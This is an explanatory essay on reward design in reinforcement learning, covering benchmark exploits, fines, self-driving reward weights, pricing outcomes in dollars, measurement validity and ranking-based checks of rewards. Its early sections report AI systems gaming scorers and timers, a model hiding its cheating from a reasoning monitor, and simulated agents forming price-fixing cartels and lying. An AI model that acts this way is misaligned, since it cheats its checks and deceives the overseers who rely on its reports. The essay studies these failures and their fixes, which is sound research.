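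The flawed test computed the right answer with a standard program and then released the memory that held it. The new program seems to have received the same memory for its own output, with the right answer still in it, so it could return that answer without doing the calculation. Sakana's system selected programs by their scores and did not use reinforcement learning, but selection rewards a false score in the same way.

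Reinforcement learning has produced similar results. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster programs, using the measured speed-up as the reward. A graphics processor can work through several queues of instructions at once, but the timer covered only the main queue. The model learned to move work into other queues, where it wasn't timed. 82 of its 250 programs did this, which produced an apparent eighteenfold speed-up overall. Li and colleagues fixed the problem by making the timer wait for every queue to finish.

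Models may do the same in tests that play no part in their training. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. When asked to speed up one program, o3 searched the running test for the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned that answer. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish.

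Such tricks are often easy to prevent once someone has found them. A designer can time the program from a separate process that the program cannot reach, use fresh inputs each time, and reject physically impossible results. For example, if a program must read 4 gigabytes of data and the processor can read 2,000 gigabytes a second, the program needs at least 2 milliseconds, so a recorded time of 0.1 milliseconds must be wrong. These fixes make the recorded time reflect the real one again without changing the objective.

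### How far can fines and penalties go?

Side effects are harder to fix because the owner may have no reason to fix them. The usual reply is that society can already give owners a reason. Courts fine companies for price-fixing, customers sue over false claims, and a designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation. A program that maximises profit after fines then has to take the harm into account. Setting the right penalty for that harm is a separate problem, but suppose someone has solved it.

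The reply works well for harm that people can see. In the real-money test, strangers who received the agents' emails complained, and Bottleneck Labs stopped the runs and cancelled the invoices. A business that kept sending such invoices would probably lose its payment account within days. Some evidence also suggests that models respond to possible penalties. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 turned down unethical actions, it seemed to be avoiding bad consequences, whereas an older Claude model had given ethical reasons.

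An expected fine depends on the chance of getting caught, which the agent may be able to reduce. Suppose collusion would earn a company 100, the fine is 600, and the authorities detect one case in four. The expected fine is 150, so collusion is unprofitable. Now suppose the agent can reduce the chance of detection to one in ten by spending 10 on hiding the collusion. The expected fine falls to 60, and collusion earns 100 − 60 − 10 = 30. An agent trained with this penalty would learn to conceal the harm, and the fine would have to exceed 900 to make concealed collusion unprofitable.

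Agents also learn slowly from rare penalties. If a certain kind of misconduct leads to a fine in one run out of 1,000, an agent that commits it in 500 training runs has about a 61 percent chance of never being fined.

A training penalty can lead a model to conceal its cheating rather than stop. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat the tests. They had a second model read its written reasoning and lowered the reward when the reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. After enough training, the model still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer mentioned it.

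The evidence from business simulations is more tentative. In internal tests, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also lied in negotiations, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend less on how much harm an act would do than on how easily someone could detect it. In one message, Fable 5 wrote that a pricing agreement could pass for "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

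The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied are an even harder case. They exchange no messages for a regulator to find, and competition law generally punishes agreements to raise prices, not high prices as such. To penalise high prices directly, a regulator would need to know what the price would have been under competition. Calvano and colleagues could calculate that it was 1.47 because they had written the demand formula themselves. In a real market nobody has that formula, and the companies that set the price have the best estimates of demand and cost.

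## How are several measured outcomes combined into one reward?

A car can record its travel time, fuel use and collisions, but its designer still has to combine minutes, litres and crashes into one number. Knox and colleagues list eight outcomes that matter in driving, which they call attributes: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. Several are easy to measure, but few are measured in the same unit.

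The right balance also depends on whose interests count. Passengers, cyclists, taxi companies and regulators want different things from a car, and driving customs vary by region. Knox and colleagues think an ideal design might need many reward functions, or one that takes local context as an input.

### Rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten closely. Only one of these described its task in full, so they usually wrote to the researchers.

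Of the 19 reward functions, 13 included reward shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying in the middle of its lane, and others penalised it for changing lanes or turning the wheel. These incentives usually encourage good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues then compared two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the second. The researchers could estimate the returns of both trips for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

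For example, the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each kilometre per hour of speed gained. It subtracts 2 for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 for the worst possible collision damage, which is the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 kilometres per hour, then leaves its lane completely and crashes halfway, scores 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while a parked car scores 0.

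### From rewards to kilometres per crash

The other two reward functions ranked the crash below staying parked, so Knox and colleagues calculated their indifference points to see how much risk they allowed. Take a simple reward function that gives a car +1 for arriving, −10 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If p is the chance of arriving safely, the same calculation as in the earlier example, p − 10(1 − p) = 0, gives p = 10/11. Driving therefore scores at least as well as staying parked even if the car crashes on one trip in every 11. At that rate it completes ten trips for each crash, and the crash ends an eleventh trip halfway. This gives Knox and colleagues' conversion to distance:

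kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

If each trip is 10 kilometres long, the simple reward function accepts a crash every 105 kilometres.

The stricter of the two published rewards is for driving through crowds. It subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second and 0.1 for every acceleration, plus a crash penalty that rises with the square of the car's speed. A successful 40-metre drive scores about −31, staying parked until the two-minute time limit scores −120, and a crash halfway scores about −2,342. Knox and colleagues print −516 for the crash, but their formula and final result both imply the larger penalty. Driving and staying parked have equal expected scores when the probability of a successful drive is p = 0.9617, which is about 25 successful drives per crash, or one crash every 1.02 kilometres. For the other reward, which is for crossing junctions, the indifference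 point is one crash every 0.11 kilometres.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues used the rates at which American drivers have police-recorded collisions. They estimated a rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by assuming that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37. This implies roughly 75,000 kilometres per crash for a sober teenager and 2,000 for a drunk one. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would still be acceptable under the stricter reward. With 10-kilometre trips, the simple reward function above would need a crash penalty of about 200 to match the drunk teenager and 7,500 to match the sober one.

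The distances are rough, partly because they depend on features of the task unrelated to danger. Halving the time limit in the crowd-driving task would reduce the penalty for staying parked from 120 to 60, and a car would then have to drive about 3.2 kilometres per crash, instead of 1.02, to match the reward for staying parked. But no plausible adjustment of this kind would close a gap of several thousandfold.

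Researchers have a practical reason for small crash penalties. An untrained agent crashes often, so if the penalty is large, staying still may earn it more reward than moving, and it may never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty from a small value to its true value as the agent improves.

### Choosing the weights directly

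Most of these reward functions are weighted sums, in which the designer multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds the results. The ratio of any two weights is the exchange rate between their attributes. If the designer gives a minute of delay a weight of −1 and a collision a weight of −10,000, they have decided that a collision is as bad as about a week of delay. No instrument can measure that ratio, and many researchers adjust their weights by trial and error until the car drives acceptably.

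A designer can also choose a weight by deciding which rankings it must never reverse. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for an agent that searches for information and then answers a question. The answer score measures how closely the answer matches the correct one, and the evidence score measures how much of the necessary evidence the agent found. Both range from 0 to 1. The reward is the answer score plus 0.25 times the evidence score, so a fully correct answer always beats one that scores zero. When answer scores are closer, the worse answer can still earn the higher reward. For example, an answer scoring 0.6 with all the evidence gets 0.85, while an answer scoring 0.8 with none gets 0.80. The researchers tried several weights on thousands of saved runs and counted such reversals before choosing 0.25.

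Attributes can also overlap. A reward function that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts the same damage to the car twice. Knox and colleagues recommend separating the shared part, for example by splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other property and repairs to the car, and then counting the repairs only once.

Even well-chosen weights can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose a car has three driving styles, which score as follows out of 10:

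| Style | Speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Gentle | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 |

If the two weights add up to 1, the mixed style always scores 4, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5. No choice of weights therefore makes the mixed style best, even though a passenger who wants every ride to be both tolerably fast and tolerably comfortable would choose it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues cite this limitation of weighted sums in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) as one reason to keep objectives separate. The designer could get the mixed style by rewarding the lower of the two scores at the end of each ride. This reward is still a single number, but it no longer splits into separate rewards for speed and comfort at each step.

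### Putting every attribute in dollars

Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding separate weights by expressing every attribute in money. The reward for a trip would be the net gain to everyone it affects, with each non-financial outcome valued at what people would be willing to pay for it. Governments already publish many such prices because they have to decide whether projects such as safer junctions are worth the cost.

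The best-known example is the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) puts it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that this is the value of reducing risk, not of any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

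The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* also sets a price for time, as a percentage of hourly income that varies with the kind of trip. Riesenberg (2026), in *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis*, uses the current figure of $21.80 per person-hour, in 2024 prices, to value a bridge that would replace a railway crossing. Every day 1,000 cars wait there for two minutes, with an average of 1.52 people in each, so the bridge would save about $403,000 worth of time a year. Trains have killed seven people at the crossing in ten years. At the 2024 figure of $13.7 million per life, preventing those deaths is worth $9.59 million a year. Because both benefits are in dollars, Riesenberg can add them and compare them with the project's $50 million cost.

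A reward function could use the same prices. A one-in-a-million chance of killing someone would cost $13.70, as much as about 38 minutes of one passenger's time. With four passengers in the car, the agent would accept that risk to arrive ten minutes sooner. Many people would object to this trade, but it is easier to see in dollars than in a bare collision penalty of −10.

The FAA also gives a range for the value of a statistical life, from $7.9 million to $18.5 million, around a central estimate of $13.2 million in 2023 prices. The same risk is worth about 22 minutes at the low end and about 51 minutes at the high end. A designer could train one agent at each end, and if both drive in much the same way, the exact price matters little.

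### Who sets the prices?

Adding up dollars leaves out who gains and who loses. The passengers gain the ten minutes, but the person who might die could be a cyclist who gains nothing. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2024) tells its analysts to also consider values such as fairness and human dignity, even when they cannot quantify them.

Prices also depend on ethical judgements that reasonable people dispute. One example is the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. E&E News' *4 things to know about EPA's new climate damage metric* reports that an interim federal estimate for 2020 was $51 per ton and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later raised it to $190. Part of the rise came from lowering the discount rate, which sets how much less a future harm counts than a present one, from 3 to 2 percent. Climate science alone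 can't determine what this rate should be. For emissions in 2025, the Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists EPA estimates of $130 at a rate of 2.5 percent, $210 at 2 percent and $360 at 1.5 percent.

In May 2025 the federal government stopped using a standard carbon price. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, told agencies they would need to put a money value on greenhouse gases in few cases or none. Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, argued that the estimates were too uncertain and would mislead the public. The Department of Transportation removed carbon dioxide from its list of prices the same month. California's transport department, Caltrans (2026), still uses $48 per ton for state purposes and $0 for federal ones.

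Such changes could alter how a car drives. Suppose a faster route saves one passenger ten minutes, worth $3.63, but burns $2.50 more fuel and emits 6 kilograms more carbon dioxide. Before counting carbon, the faster route is worth $1.13 more than the slower one. At $130 per ton, the extra emissions cost $0.78, so the faster route is still better. At $210 per ton, they cost $1.26, so the slower route is better. With no carbon price, the reward favors the faster route, though that route's effect on the climate is the same at every price.

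Other official prices have changed this year. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that in February 2026 the US consumer safety agency withdrew 2024 guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that in January the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, saying its earlier figures had given false precision. The Department of Transportation still prices fine particles, at about $971,000 per ton in Caltrans's table.

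Leaving an outcome out of a reward function gives it a weight of zero. An official, by contrast, can read about an unpriced benefit and take it into account, so the EPA can reasonably say that declining to price health effects does not mean ignoring them (quoted in Carrier Management, 2026).

### Attributes that are hard to price

Some attributes of driving have no official price because nobody has settled what to measure. Knox and colleagues tried to define three of them, starting with progress. If progress is the fraction of the route covered, which adds up to 1 over a complete trip, then a taxi service that always leaves its passengers halfway has the same average, 0.5, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second for their own commutes. The value of a partial trip also depends on the passenger's plans.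 Someone on the way to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses far more by stopping short than someone who wants a snack, and the car usually won't have this information.

They next considered measuring lawfulness by the penalties for breaking the law. These include fines, hours spent with police and courts, and possibly time in prison, which have no obvious common unit. The penalties also leave out harm to other people. If the designer adds that harm, the collision penalty may already count some of it. The car would also need a usable record of the traffic laws and penalties in every region where it drives.

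Passenger experience was the third. A driver who brakes late but safely can frighten a passenger, and a reward based on collisions would not reflect that. Passengers could report how they felt in surveys, but their answers may be biased, and answering questions after every ride would annoy them. Knox and colleagues wonder whether recording if people use the service again would be better. Repeat use is easy to record, but it also depends on fares and on what other transport is available.

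Because of these difficulties, a financial reward for driving would mix researched prices with guesses, and putting both in a single unit could make the guesses look as well founded as the researched prices. Designers can still use money for the attributes that already have defensible prices.

### Setting limits instead of prices

A designer can also set a limit on some attributes and tell the agent to do as well as possible on the one that remains. The cooling system described earlier worked in this way, minimising energy use while keeping temperatures and other readings within bounds. For a car, the designer might limit the crash rate and minimise travel time. Suppose the car has these three options:

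| Driving style | Minutes per trip | Crashes per million trips |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 34 | 1 |
| Ordinary | 30 | 2 |
| Fast | 28 | 5 |

With a limit of two crashes per million trips, the agent chooses the ordinary style. The designer never has to say how many minutes a crash is worth, and a regulator can easily understand the rule and check whether the car obeys it.

The limit still implies a trade-off between crashes and delay. A weighted sum would select the same style if it counted each crash as equal to between about 670,000 and 4 million minutes of delay. The limit also treats risks just above and just below it very differently. If the designer lowers it to 1.9 and the agent has to stick to one style, every trip takes four minutes longer. Below the limit, the agent gets no reward for extra safety, so it has no reason to prefer a style that is as fast as the ordinary one and twice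 as safe. A limit of zero would keep the car parked, since all driving carries some risk.

Limits therefore work best where people already think in thresholds, as with speed limits and red lights. They are less useful for comfort or fuel use, where every small change makes the outcome slightly better or worse. With several limits at once, there may be no action that satisfies them all, as sometimes happened with the cooling system.

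### Choosing the weights after training

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a separate reward for each attribute. It typically learns a range of policies, each suited to a different balance between the attributes, and someone chooses the balance later.

Suppose one learned policy takes 30 minutes and 2 litres of fuel, and another takes 35 minutes and 1.5 litres. Fuel costs $1.20 a litre, so the slower policy saves $0.60. For a passenger whose time is worth $21.80 an hour, the extra five minutes cost $1.82, so the faster policy is better. For a parcel whose delay costs $5 an hour, they cost only $0.42, so the slower policy is better. The owner can switch between the policies without more training. Knox and colleagues point out that this flexibility suits driving, because fuel prices change often.

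Some methods combine the policies during a trip. For each policy, the agent learns the total of each attribute to expect if it takes a given action and then follows that policy. It multiplies these totals by the current weights, adds the results, and takes the action with the highest sum under any of the policies. This works if the reward is a weighted sum of the attributes, and it lets the agent respond to weights it never saw in training.

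Another advantage is that people can compare journeys instead of abstract weights. It is easier to choose between a 30-minute journey that uses 2 litres of fuel and a 35-minute journey that uses 1.5 litres than to say how much fuel a minute is worth. But the number of possible trade-offs grows quickly with the number of attributes, and somebody still has to choose one before the car sets off.

### Is a single number enough?

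Researchers disagree about whether an agent should have a single reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise a single numerical reward. For example, a squirrel that maximises the food it eats needs to perceive, remember and plan. They said a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regarded multi-objective learning as a specialised case, and argued that solutions to specialised cases do not usually generalise.

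Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They add that a single number cannot represent some preferences, such as the strict priority of safety over speed discussed earlier.

Their argument about changing goals matters more in practice. An agent that has seen only the total reward can't tell how much of it came from comfort, so it must relearn if its owner starts to care more about comfort. An agent that receives separate rewards can learn about comfort even while comfort has little weight.

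Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, that work on different timescales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. But they acknowledge that evolution selects only for reproductive success. A defender of Silver and colleagues could answer that a single criterion was therefore enough to produce all these drives, even if no animal pursues it directly.

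Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Silver and colleagues ask whether maximising one reward could produce intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues doubt that it could produce all of intelligence, and argue that designers should avoid a single reward even if it could, because it risks unsafe or unethical behaviour. Bowling and colleagues ask only whether a single reward can express a goal, and prove that it can whenever people's preferences meet five conditions. The driving papers had a more basic problem: their designers could choose any crash penalty, and most chose one that made crashing better than staying parked. Keeping the rewards separate would not have given them the right penalty, but they could have seen how often each policy crashed before choosing one.

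## Why is a reward harder to write when nothing measures success?

A designer who picks the wrong crash penalty can still count the crashes, but there is no similar count for whether a program gives good advice or teaches well. For these tasks, the designer has to decide what to measure and has no reliable way to check that decision. Designers usually respond by rewarding behaviour they expect to lead to success, then adjusting the reward until the program seems to behave well, but both practices cause further problems.

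### Turning a concept into a measurement

Social scientists often study things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. They call these constructs and infer them from things they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) recommends the same methods to computer scientists. Measuring someone's height with a ruler takes a few decisions, such as whether to include shoes, but the result of measuring a construct like helpfulness depends mostly on what the designer decides to observe.

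A measure should first of all be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

A measure also needs construct validity, the extent to which it captures the construct it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide this into seven aspects. The table applies them to one possible measure of an assistant's helpfulness, the share of users who rate its answers as helpful.

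| Aspect | Question about the ratings |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the highest-rated answers look helpful? |
| Content validity | Do the ratings cover everything that makes an answer helpful, including whether it is true? |
| Convergent validity | Do they agree with other measures of helpfulness that researchers have already validated? |
| Discriminant validity | Do they partly measure something else, such as politeness? |
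| Predictive validity | Do people who get highly rated answers go on to solve their problems? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the ratings support well-founded beliefs about helpfulness, for instance that experts give better answers than novices? |
| Consequential validity | What happens once people start to use the ratings? |

A precise measure can still have poor validity. Some American health programmes offer extra care to the patients who need it most, and many use a model that predicts future medical costs to choose those patients. Costs are easy to record, but they depend on access to care as well as health. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with similar needs, and only 18 percent of the patients one such model selected were Black. A model that predicted costs perfectly would have had the same problem. As Jacobs and Wallach explain, researchers found the problem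 by comparing the predictions with patients' actual health, which the model did not use.

People also disagree about what some constructs mean. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes about how to measure fairness are really disputes about what fairness is. Helpfulness has the same problem. If a student asks an assistant to write an essay, one person may think it helpful to write it, and another to teach the student how. The designer has to choose between these views before measuring helpfulness.

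### Nothing to check the reward against

When success can be measured directly, a designer can use that measure to test a substitute reward. If a shop rewards its ordering program for keeping the shelves full, the shop's accounts will soon show whether full shelves are profitable. But a designer who rewards an assistant for good ratings has no direct measure of helpfulness to check the ratings against.

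Comparing the ratings with another measure of helpfulness is one way to check them, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that this gives a false sense of security if nobody has validated the other measure. Their example is COMPAS, a program that the American justice system uses to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS counts a new arrest as a new offence, so it includes false arrests and misses crimes that never lead to an arrest. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that rely on arrests, because they all make the same error.

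Formulas exist for measuring the distance between two reward functions, but *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a designer can use them to check a reward only if the true reward is already available. The more common method is to train an agent on the proposed reward and watch what it does. Training takes a lot of computation, and an observer will catch only visible faults.

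A rising reward can be a misleading sign of progress. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes training language models with process reward models, which score each step of a written solution. With two of these reward models, the reward rose quickly while answer accuracy fell, because the language models had started writing long, repetitive solutions. The researchers could see this because they could check the final answers. On a task without checkable answers, the rising reward would have looked like success.

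### Rewarding the steps towards a goal

In chess, the goal is easy to separate from the means. Van Roy (2025) notes in *Reward Learning* that a player cares about protecting the queen only because it helps to win, so the reward can depend on the result alone. The designer of an advice program has no such result to measure, but probably has firm ideas about what leads to good advice, such as asking questions first and citing sources. If the designer rewards these steps, the program will treat them as goals in themselves.

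*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step that people value can make the worst possible policy optimal.

The example has three states. The agent starts in a common state, where its true reward is 0. If it tries to leave, it has a small chance at each step of reaching an intermediate state, where its true reward is −1. From there it can either stay or move on to the goal, where it receives a large prize. After the goal it always returns to the common state. Since the task never ends, the agent tries to maximise its average reward per step.

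Suppose the prize is 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 50. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 52 steps, or about 0.37 per step, which is the best possible average.

Now suppose the designer knows that the agent has to pass through the intermediate state, and encourages it by changing the reward there from −1 to 1. The averages per step become:

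| Policy | True reward | Changed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remain in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Go to the intermediate state and stay | −1 | 1 |

Under the changed reward, the agent does best by staying in the intermediate state forever, even though that policy has the lowest true average reward of any. The prize is still worth 20 times as much as a step in the intermediate state, but the agent can collect it only about once every 52 steps.

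If the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 15, a full cycle takes only 17 steps. Under the changed reward, always moving on then earns 21/17, or about 1.24, per step. Staying earns 1 per step, so the right policy is still the best. Marklund and colleagues give the exact condition in the extended version of the paper, and it implies that the preference flips when the chance falls below 1 in 19. At 1 in 50, any reward above about 0.39 for the intermediate state, or 2 percent of the prize, flips the preference.

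Marklund and colleagues also prove a more general result about this example. They define the value of a state as the future reward that the best policy can expect from it, compared with that policy's long-run average. They then consider proxies that mix value into the reward, which, apart from changes of scale, have this form:

proxy reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

For any β above zero, the worst policy is optimal under the proxy if the prize is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. With β = 0.1, for example, the proof covers every case where the prize is above 900 and the chance is below 1 in 30.

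The theorem applies only to these three states. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble in any task where the agent can't return to the goal often but can easily return to a promising state on the way. One example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and completing the level ends the game. An agent trained on a reward learned from people's judgements climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

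Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often asks patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, perhaps for a minute at first, then longer. If the AI is rewarded each time a patient resists for a minute, and cured patients stop coming, it can get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise and never curing anyone. A company would presumably notice and fix this, but Marklund and colleagues point out that the AI might then get stuck on some other step.

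The shaping method of Ng and colleagues, described earlier, would avoid the trap in the three-state example. If the intermediate state has a potential of 2 and the others 0, the agent gains 2 when it arrives, loses 2 when it leaves, and gains nothing by staying. But this method adds to a true reward that the designer already has, including the prize of 20. A designer who can't measure good advice has no prize to put at the end, so the agent may receive only the rewards for steps.

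Language models have exploited rewards for steps even when the reward also depended on the result. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the reward gave 60 percent of the weight to the verdict on the whole solution and 40 percent to the average score of its steps. Models trained on it learned to split simple operations into many small steps. If a solution has three correct steps and one wrong one, splitting each correct step into three raises the share of correct steps from 75 to 90 percent. This adds 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 to the reward without improving the solution. In *Stop Summation* (2025), adding up the rewards for individual steps led a model to write more about its thinking and less of the actual solution.

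### Adjusting the reward until one system works

Most designers refine a reward by trial and error. They train an agent, look at the result, change the reward and try again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92 percent said they had designed their most recent reward function this way. The final reward may suit only the algorithm and settings that the designer was using.

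Booth and colleagues tested whether the same reward functions work well under different training settings. In the gridworld with food and water, they trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training. They then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With 107 reward functions and four algorithms, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

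The 30 experts in the main study each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They tried about four reward functions on average. In the final submissions, 83 percent of the reward functions worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent also worked when they were in opposite corners, which leaves the 53 percent mentioned earlier.

One participant wrote a reward function that worked in some layouts but failed in others. It gave the agent 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The agent did best by fetching the food if it was close to the water, but if it was far away, the agent could earn more by standing at the water and drinking. The positions changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained only a few agents might never have seen the hardest layout.

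Booth and colleagues then looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked on the easy layout. They tested all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), a reward the participant had rejected did substantially better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. In one case, the rejected reward kept the agent fed for an average of about 28 steps out of 200 during training, compared with 0.2 for the submitted one. The 68 percent may overstate the problem, because a difference of four steps per run with just one algorithm was enough to count as overfitting.

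Almost all the participants (97 percent) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the simple score. The participants were mostly graduate students working on a single small task, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But they knew exactly how to measure success, and many designers don't. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their method of studying reward design needs such a measure. Without one, a designer has to judge each attempt by whether the behaviour looks right, which probably makes these mistakes harder to notice.

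### Testing a reward against a ranking

People can often rank outcomes that they can't score. A head teacher might struggle to mark two lessons out of 100 but have no doubt about which was better. A designer can use these rankings to test a reward function, by checking whether it puts a set of examples in the same order as a person who knows the task would.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues turned this into a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some runs, or gambles between runs, and the reward function ranks the same ones by expected return. The coefficient then compares the two rankings one pair at a time:

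coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Here P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Doubling every reward doesn't change the result. Ng and colleagues' form of shaping doesn't change it either if the runs in each pair start in the same way.

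In the earlier car example, the reward function ranked a trip with a 10 percent chance of a crash above staying parked, while many people would rank them the other way. Adding a certain arrival and a certain crash gives four options, which form six pairs. The two rankings agree on five of these pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient counts every pair equally, but the one disagreement is about whether the car should set off at all, which matters far more than some of the other pairs. Designers should therefore also check which pairs are wrong, since the score can look fairly good despite a serious error.

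Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two reward functions for the food and water task and could consult an expert's ranking of 12 runs. They picked the reward function that trained better agents 65 percent of the time without the coefficient, 93 percent with it, and 95 percent when they also saw a plot of where the rankings differed. The coefficient also reduced their reported mental workload from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale, and 82 percent preferred having it.

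However, the researchers produced the ranking from the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, without an expert. Harder tasks lack this kind of measure. The study is therefore good evidence that an accurate ranking helps designers, but it can't show whether people would supply an accurate one. The participants also chose between finished reward functions instead of writing their own.

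The follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human judgements. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from *Lunar Lander*, a simulator in which an agent lands a spacecraft between two flags, and chose the better attempt in each pair. Eleven other practitioners then watched 15 of these pairs and set the eight weights of a reward function. All eleven could see the returns their weights gave to the clips, but only six could also see the coefficient.

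Agents trained on rewards from the six people who saw the coefficient landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the five who didn't see it. The six also reported a 30 percent lower workload. But the groups were tiny, and results varied greatly within them. The average and standard error for the five people without the coefficient imply that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did.

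Even with the coefficient, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. Weights that a program learned from the same 148 judgements did about as well, producing a landing on the pad in 70 percent of attempts, while the simulator's own reward did so in 100 percent.

Having a language model write the reward from a description of the goal may not spare designers this work. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 very detailed descriptions of known reward functions and used the coefficient to compare the rewards it wrote with the originals. In a traffic simulator, its rewards scored a perfect 1.00 when the only aim was to maximise average speed, but only 0.17 when the aim was to balance speed against safe distances between cars.

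Another method fitted a reward to Gemini's choices between pairs of imagined outcomes, using the same descriptions. In a simulation of insulin treatment where the aim was to minimise health risks, this raised the score from 0.21 to 0.84. In the harder traffic task, it raised the score only from 0.17 to 0.20. Comparing outcomes can therefore work much better than writing a reward directly, but it doesn't always. No human judges took part, so it is unclear whether people could sensibly compare imagined outcomes, some of which may be physically impossible.

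A ranking can only test a reward on the runs it includes. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing runs that differ widely, and found that in the gridworld, 12 well-chosen runs gave similar results to 1,200. A more complicated task may need many more runs, and an agent in training may discover behaviour that nobody thought to rank.

People can also confuse means with ends when they rank attempts at a task. Someone comparing two unfinished games of *Montezuma's Revenge* would probably prefer the one with the player higher up the ladder, so a reward for climbing would match their ranking. Comparing finished games avoids this problem. For advice about a career or a long illness, though, people may have to wait years to compare the results.

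## What happens when only the measurable part of a goal is rewarded?

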